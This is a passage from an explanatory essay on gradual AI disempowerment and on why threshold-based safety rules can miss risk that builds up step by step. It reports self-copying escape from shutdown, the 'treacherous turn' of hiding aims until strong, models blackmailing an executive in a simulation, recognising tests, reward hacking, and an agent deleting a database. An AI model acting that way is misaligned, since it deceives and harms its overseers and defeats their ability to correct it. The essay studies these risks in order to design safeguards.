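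2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces the labour and thought, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate choices also lose force.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
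5. Each institution influences the others, so a failure in one can spread.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

Companies need people as workers and as customers. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI systems did nearly all the work, wages would shrink, and without redistribution most people would have less to spend. Companies would have less reason to make what those people want, and a strike would no longer stop production. Workers might stop training for a job before AI could do it, which would give employers even more reason to automate.

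States also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from something like oil. Rentier governments can neglect their citizens because they depend less on them for money. The comparison supports the argument only partly, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, at least for some decades.

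Human needs have limited how harmful cultural ideas can become, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea harmful to people could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can afford food again, but they now depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax.

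People could remain rich throughout this process. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), even a complete loss of influence is permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether they could reverse the delegation.

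### Could people take control back?

Ownership is one reason to think people could keep control. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people will still own the companies, land and computers when they no longer earn wages. The income from AI labour would go to these owners, who could have AI systems invest it for them. If the systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Davidson sees a serious danger that a small group will hold nearly all the power, but he thinks it about ten times less likely that everyone will lose power even though developers have solved misalignment. The few people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate.

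However, ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses all her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives on dividends has no other income if the state stops protecting them. People without shares would lose their influence either way, so Davidson's objection doesn't apply to them.

Voters are another possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company through which AI systems could hold assets, argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. People could also tax these companies and redistribute the money. Democracies already delegate important decisions to central banks and courts without losing control of their future.

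*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to institutions works because legislatures can judge how an institution performs and take its powers back. This check would weaken if an AI system understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the system. Taking work back also requires people who can do it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that lost expertise and money already spent make it harder for a public agency to reverse a decision to delegate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgment as a costly delay and delegate more, which leaves people with less of the skill they would need to object.

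These replies are mostly theoretical, and there is still little evidence that individuals lose skills by using AI. But an agency can lose its expertise by not replacing experts who retire, even if no individual loses skills.

People can also keep formal power after they lose real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them. Voters could likewise keep their elections while AI systems wrote the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians. But the history of the monarchy also suggests that people would notice they were losing power, as kings did. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded.

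Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out the feedback that slows it down, such as protest, political movements and refusal to use the technology. People respond to what they expect to happen, so widespread fear of losing control could change events long before anyone loses it. Jedlička acknowledges that the conflict might itself cause great disruption. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken such resistance, but they would still have to show that this would work everywhere.

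Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that served their interests might govern better. That is a good reason to delegate some decisions, but people would have to be sure that the system served their interests before giving up the means to correct it. The experiments with tests that models can recognise suggest that this would be hard to establish.

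Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people still have, for example by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A firm could also test its ability to take work back by switching the invoice agent off for a week every year and having its staff pay the bills. If they couldn't, the manager would find out while there was still time to hire and train someone.

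## Why small increases may matter more than one threshold

None of the firm's decisions between Setting A and Setting D looks momentous. Many rules for dangerous technology, though, require more safeguards only from those who cross a threshold, such as a certain level of ability. This works well if the risk jumps at that level, but if the risk builds up over many steps like the firm's, the rules may apply too late or never.

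### How one step could change everything

Some abilities matter little until they are nearly complete. An agent that can almost survive a shutdown still stops when somebody switches it off. But if an agent can reliably copy itself to computers outside its owners' control, the copies keep running after the owners switch off the original, and the owners may not get another chance to stop them.

Gradual improvement can produce a sudden change of this kind. Suppose that escaping takes 100 steps and that any mistake ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would escape in about 5% of attempts. At 99% it would escape in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. The per-step success rates of the weakest and strongest agents differ by less than three percentage points, and a tester who looked only at single steps might not notice.

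Automating AI research could be another turning point, because better AI would help to build still better AI. Suppose that each improvement leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total is then

1 + r + r^2 + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.8, the original improvement ends up five times as large, and if r is 0.9, it ends up ten times as large. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else runs short, such as computer chips. Raising r from 0.9 to 1 therefore changes the outcome far more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

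*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) notes that larger models and longer training can also abruptly increase reward hacking, because a more capable model finds loopholes in the scoring that a weaker one misses.

The most worrying possibility is that a system behaves well only while it is weak. Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system with aims of its own does best to cooperate while people can correct it or shut it down, but it loses that reason to cooperate once it can resist them. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong enough to resist.

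This requires a system that can hide its aims consistently, and a less skilful one would probably reveal them first. The models that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's simulated office did so openly enough for researchers to count the cases. But people can't rely on tests to reveal such behaviour, because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

Clear lines also make gradual pressure easier to resist. A manager who has promised never to let the agent pay a new supplier without approval can easily tell when someone proposes to break that promise, which they could not easily do if they had only promised to be "careful".

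### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a line of this sort. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that programmers have laid out.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
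4. The model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Only the last level is fully autonomous, and Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should build it, at least where the agent can go beyond limits set in advance. At the first four levels, developers still control the code that the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could get around that block in a way nobody foresaw.

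A false alarm in 1980 illustrates the danger of giving up control. American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

However, Mitchell and colleagues think that risk begins before the fifth level. They consider fourteen values, including privacy and security, and conclude that for nine of them the risks grow as the agent gains autonomy. For the other five, such as efficiency, more autonomy can bring both benefits and risks. They base this on research, product descriptions and case studies. They don't have accident rates for each level, so the claim that risk rises with every level is a reasoned judgement.

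Mitchell and colleagues also draw their line in an awkward place. Coding agents write and run new code all day, and whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how firmly their software confines them. Most of the AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could run any code they wrote. The invoice agent never writes code and would sit at the fourth level in all four settings, even when it pays out 306,000 euros a month that nobody has checked. Mitchell and colleagues would surely see a growing risk there, but their ban would not prevent it.

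### What builds up below the line

Small harms can add up to a large one without any single incident crossing a threshold. If 10,000 firms each lost 200,000 dollars a year to mistaken payments, the total would be 2 billion dollars, but no single incident would approach the 1.4 billion dollar minimum that Stix and colleagues set for loss of control. Chan and colleagues give the real example of a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, though each rent it recommended would have looked like an ordinary business decision.

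Many small losses are easier to bear than one large loss of the same total size if they are independent and reversible, and insurers deal with such losses every day. Defenders of thresholds can make this point, but losses from AI agents may not be independent, because agents that share a model can all make the same mistake in the same week.

A further problem for thresholds is that autonomy can grow in several ways at once. Chan and colleagues don't define an agent by a single cut-off. They describe four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

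- people give it a goal without spelling out how to reach it
- its actions affect the world without a person in between
- it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective
- it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period

A firm can also raise several settings at once. Suppose that the damage the invoice agent could do before anyone noticed is proportional to its spending limit (its permissions), the hours it runs between checks (duration), the range of purchases it handles (scope) and the number of copies the firm runs. The firm requires a formal review of any change above 25%. In one quarter, four managers each raise a different one of these settings by 20%. None of the changes requires a review, but together they more than double the possible damage (1.2^4 is about 2.07). After four such quarters, each setting has roughly doubled and the possible damage is about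 18 times what it was.

People also tend to compare each step with the last one. If the firm raises its 5,000-euro limit by 10% every quarter, the limit reaches about 33,600 euros after five years. A manager who would have rejected that figure at the start might approve all 20 increases, because each is small compared with the current limit. The normalisation of deviance before the Challenger disaster happened in a similar way. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the same habit among researchers, who tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so each generation accepted smaller stocks.

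Comparing a step with the previous one is sometimes reasonable. Five years of well-checked payments are good evidence, and 33,600 euros might be a sensible limit by then. But the firm checks less as the limit rises, so later increases may rest on weaker evidence than early ones.

Finally, dependence makes the steps hard to reverse. The clerk spends about 33 hours a month on invoices in Setting A and only three in Setting C. A month after the change, the firm could easily return to Setting A. Two years later, it would have to find 30 hours of skilled work every month from people who now have other jobs, and its suppliers might have come to expect payment on the same day. Going back would be harder even if the agent had not changed. A review triggered by a threshold may therefore come when the firm depends too heavily on the agent to reduce its autonomy.

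The same can happen to a whole society. Chan and colleagues describe how separate groups might each hand more central tasks to AI systems because each benefits. The resulting loss of collective control might never pose enough risk to any one group for it to worry, and gradual disempowerment could also begin this way.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies this contrast to human extinction and to declines from which humanity never recovers. The usual account describes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, causes an abrupt worldwide disaster. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could otherwise have withstood causes it to collapse.

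Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack triggers the collapse, but most of the damage happens because society was already weakened.

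This scenario shows that such a path is conceivable but not that it is likely, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is evidence of resilience as well as fragility.

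The accumulative account also has a threshold, the point at which society can no longer absorb a shock. That point depends on banks, power grids and public trust, and no AI company can find it by testing a model. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't know which early signs would show that a society is approaching it.

### Equal risks, different remedies

A simple model shows how a slow increase can be as dangerous as a sudden one. Let the hazard be the yearly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, provided that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all the years gives the total hazard, H, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

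cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−H)

If the hazard of catastrophe rises evenly from 0 to 1% a year over ten years, it averages 0.5% a year, so the cumulative hazard H is 0.05 and the cumulative risk is about 4.9%. That is almost the same as the risk in a future where there is no danger until an AI system crosses some threshold in the fifth year, which brings a single 5% chance of catastrophe.

But they need different remedies. A threshold rule might require safeguards strict enough to prevent nine out of ten catastrophes at the point where a system crosses the threshold. Step-by-step safeguards might halve the risk at every stage, including that one.

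| Rule | Slowly rising hazard | Single event at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 5% |
| Threshold rule only | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Step-by-step safeguards only | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Both | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The threshold rule does nothing about the slowly rising hazard because no threshold is crossed. A rule could instead take effect when the hazard itself reached 0.5% a year. If safeguards then kept the hazard at that level, the ten-year risk would fall from 4.9% to 3.7%. Such a rule would be hard to apply, however, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

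The two futures also differ after the tenth year. The single event has passed and adds no further risk, but if the slowly rising hazard levels off at 1% a year for another ten years, the cumulative risk reaches about 14%.

All these percentages are invented, and the real hazard could rise slowly and also jump several times. Researchers could establish some of the facts that determine which view is closer to the truth.

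| What matters | Favours a threshold | Favours attention to every step |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous abilities arrive | Suddenly, between one model and the next | Smoothly, over many models |
| Where most harm comes from | A few rare disasters | Many losses that add up or weaken society |
| What tests can detect | The dangerous ability, before anyone can use it | Only parts of it, or different things in different tests |
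| How easily people can go back | Easily, until the threshold | Less easily after each step |

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI abilities grow smoothly. METR's time horizons have risen fairly steadily, and the longest turns in Claude Code grew without jumps when new models came out. But these figures describe ordinary work, and as the 100-step escape shows, a smooth rise in skill can come with a sudden change in what an agent can accomplish.

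Whether an agent passes a safety threshold could depend heavily on which test the regulator picks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four agent safety tests ranked twelve models. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. Part of the reason may be that the tests covered three different kinds of risk, and a model can be good at refusing criminals but bad at spotting malicious instructions in an email. With only four tests, the comparison could also have missed modest agreement.

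### Thresholds in current rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks built around thresholds. Each company defines levels of AI ability that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on use, according to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the lower one if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled research engineer would. It reaches the higher one if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. The framework lists the ability to work alone for long periods only as an area for further research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025,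 also has thresholds for speeding up and automating AI research, along with levels of reasoning that could help a model undermine human control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds related to autonomy. One concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to work independently and conceal what they do, so that sabotage with catastrophic later effects becomes plausible. A company could cross this threshold just by relying more on a model it already has, so the threshold is closer to the gradual view than a test of ability alone would be.

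The other threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which two conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI.
- The automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably speed progress up further.

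Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. If AI systems would normally become nine times as powerful in a year by some measure, they would instead become 81 times as powerful. This is much harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

The European Union's Code of Practice leaves more of the detail to developers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that follow it must evaluate their models with the tools and software an agent would use. They must set risk tiers linked to a model's abilities and add a safety margin for uncertainty and later improvements. If a risk is unacceptable, or may foreseeably become so, they must restrict the model or withhold it. The margin lowers the threshold for action, which helps if abilities grow faster than expected.

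The AI Act itself is less suited to gradual change. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on the assumption that an AI system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. That assumption fails every time the firm changes the invoice agent's settings. Most thresholds in the company frameworks would also miss these changes, because they concern what a model can do and not what a customer permits it to do.

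### Just short of double

Anthropic's threshold for automated research had its first serious test in 2026, and the result shows how hard it is to set a single threshold for a capability that grows gradually. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One of METR's objections was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

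Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

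METR then published its own findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that extra computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

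The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It provides little evidence about research that has no clear right answer. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

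Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

A rule that applies when a company expects progress to double can give people time to prepare, whereas one that requires proof would apply only after the doubling had happened. But relying on expectations also leaves more to the company's judgement, and a company with a product to sell might be slow to predict a doubling. Outside reviewers can partly correct for this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by the time of the August report.

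In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. A company can therefore cross a threshold without being in immediate danger. It can also be in danger below the threshold, since a speed-up of 1.97 is no safer than one of 2.00. The threshold is useful mainly because it forces a decision. Anthropic plans to respond with security research, outside reviews and complete logs of its important AI development work, which AI systems would search for problems. It does not promise to stop on its own, because it thinks less careful rivals would then set the pace.

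### Does gradual change give people time to learn?

Supporters of gradual deployment see small steps as the safest way to introduce a new technology because people can learn from minor mistakes and adjust before the stakes rise, which a sudden jump in ability would not allow. For example, Replit began separating live data from test data after its agent deleted a customer's database, and Uber went back to two operators per car after the fatal crash in Tempe.

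This reply is strong when people notice the harm, can trace it to its cause and can still recover. For example, when an agent pays a supplier twice, usually the supplier or the clerk notices, the records show what happened, and the firm asks for its money back.

People can't learn from small failures when the harm stays hidden or arrives late. Tenants whose rent rises by a few per cent, for example, can't tell whether an algorithm, a housing shortage or a greedy landlord is responsible. People also can't learn when a system conceals its mistakes, or behaves well only because they are watching. In a treacherous turn, where a system behaves well until it is too powerful for people to stop, the small early failures they could learn from would never occur.

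The speed of change also matters. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years. Laws take longer than that. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have now postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the system. A company can react faster than a parliament, but only if someone is responsible for noticing that conditions have changed.

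Progress might also speed up just when people need more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and infers from a simple extrapolation that AI could be fully improving itself within a year. That forecast goes well beyond METR's estimate, which has a wide range and covers only well-defined tasks. But even if the forecast is several years too early, it is a reason not to assume the next steps will come as slowly as the last ones.

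Gradual change gives useful warning only if people can still act on what they learn. By the time a firm discovers that its AI agent chooses suppliers badly, it may have nobody left who knows how to choose good ones.

### Lines along a slope

Treating agency as a matter of degree is compatible with setting a threshold. Chan and colleagues, who take the gradual view, also suggest a threshold above which society could keep AI systems out of areas such as energy, finance and criminal justice. A threshold can be a point on a continuous scale where people agree to stop and decide how to proceed, even if danger doesn't begin there.

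Several thresholds work better than one. In the earlier example, the hazard rises evenly to 1% over ten years. If safeguards remove a quarter of it once the unprotected hazard would have passed 0.25%, half after 0.5%, and three quarters after 0.75%, the cumulative risk falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. In practice, the thresholds would have to use something people can measure, such as the amount of money an agent can spend unchecked. Anthropic allows for this approach in its policy, where it says that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

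Autonomy certificates would apply a similar idea to individual agents. Feng and colleagues criticise company frameworks for assessing only whether a system can complete a dangerous task alone, when an agent that needs one quick approval may be almost as risky. They propose that an independent body certify the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent for testing, along with evidence that it never exceeds that level. The agent would need a new certificate if it were given a new tool or moved to a new environment.

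This would catch some changes that a threshold for models misses, such as giving an invoice agent access to the firm's email. But raising the spending limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros might not affect the certificate, because the clerk would still be an approver. The certificate also goes to the developer, not to the firm that sets the limit. Feng and colleagues also suggest a faster procedure for minor updates to an agent that already has approval. That is sensible for a single update, but a developer could get 20 minor updates approved this way, each compared only with the previous version. The certifying body could prevent this by requiring a full test once the total change reaches a set amount.

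Toh and Jain would tie autonomy more directly to stricter conditions. They sort AI systems into three tiers of access, from open use for learning to controlled use by vetted organisations. They judge each system's ability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these calls for, so modest ability can't offset alarming autonomy. The rule is blunt, though. An invoice agent in Setting B follows plans with human checkpoints, which suits the middle tier. In Setting C it has delegated authority over payments, which could push it into the top tier, meant for the most powerful AI systems. If the rule treats a 40-euro bill like critical infrastructure, firms will probably ignore it or describe their agents misleadingly.

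Looking only at the highest score can also miss the combined effect of several moderate ones, like the four 20% increases that doubled the possible damage. To catch this, the firm could multiply the changes in permissions, duration, scope and number of copies, and hold a full review whenever the result had doubled since the last one. Every review would compare the agent with Setting A as well as with the previous quarter. Larger steps would require more protection, such as a cap on total daily payments, a one-day delay or a test of whether the staff can still do the work.

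Some restrictions should stay fixed however well the agent performs. The firm might decide that the agent can never edit its own logs, change its own limits or block the off-switch, because a mistake about any of these could leave the firm unable to discover other mistakes. Kasirzadeh proposes a similar division for society. Central authorities would control the development of the most advanced AI, as they do with nuclear weapons, while separate bodies would monitor banking, energy and other sectors and share their findings.

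Running totals and reviews take time, and a firm whose rivals skip them has a reason to skip them too. A doubling is also an arbitrary trigger for a review, and the total includes only what the firm thinks to measure. It would not show that a clerk had stopped reading the approvals. But it would at least have flagged the quarter in which four managers each made a change too small to need a review.
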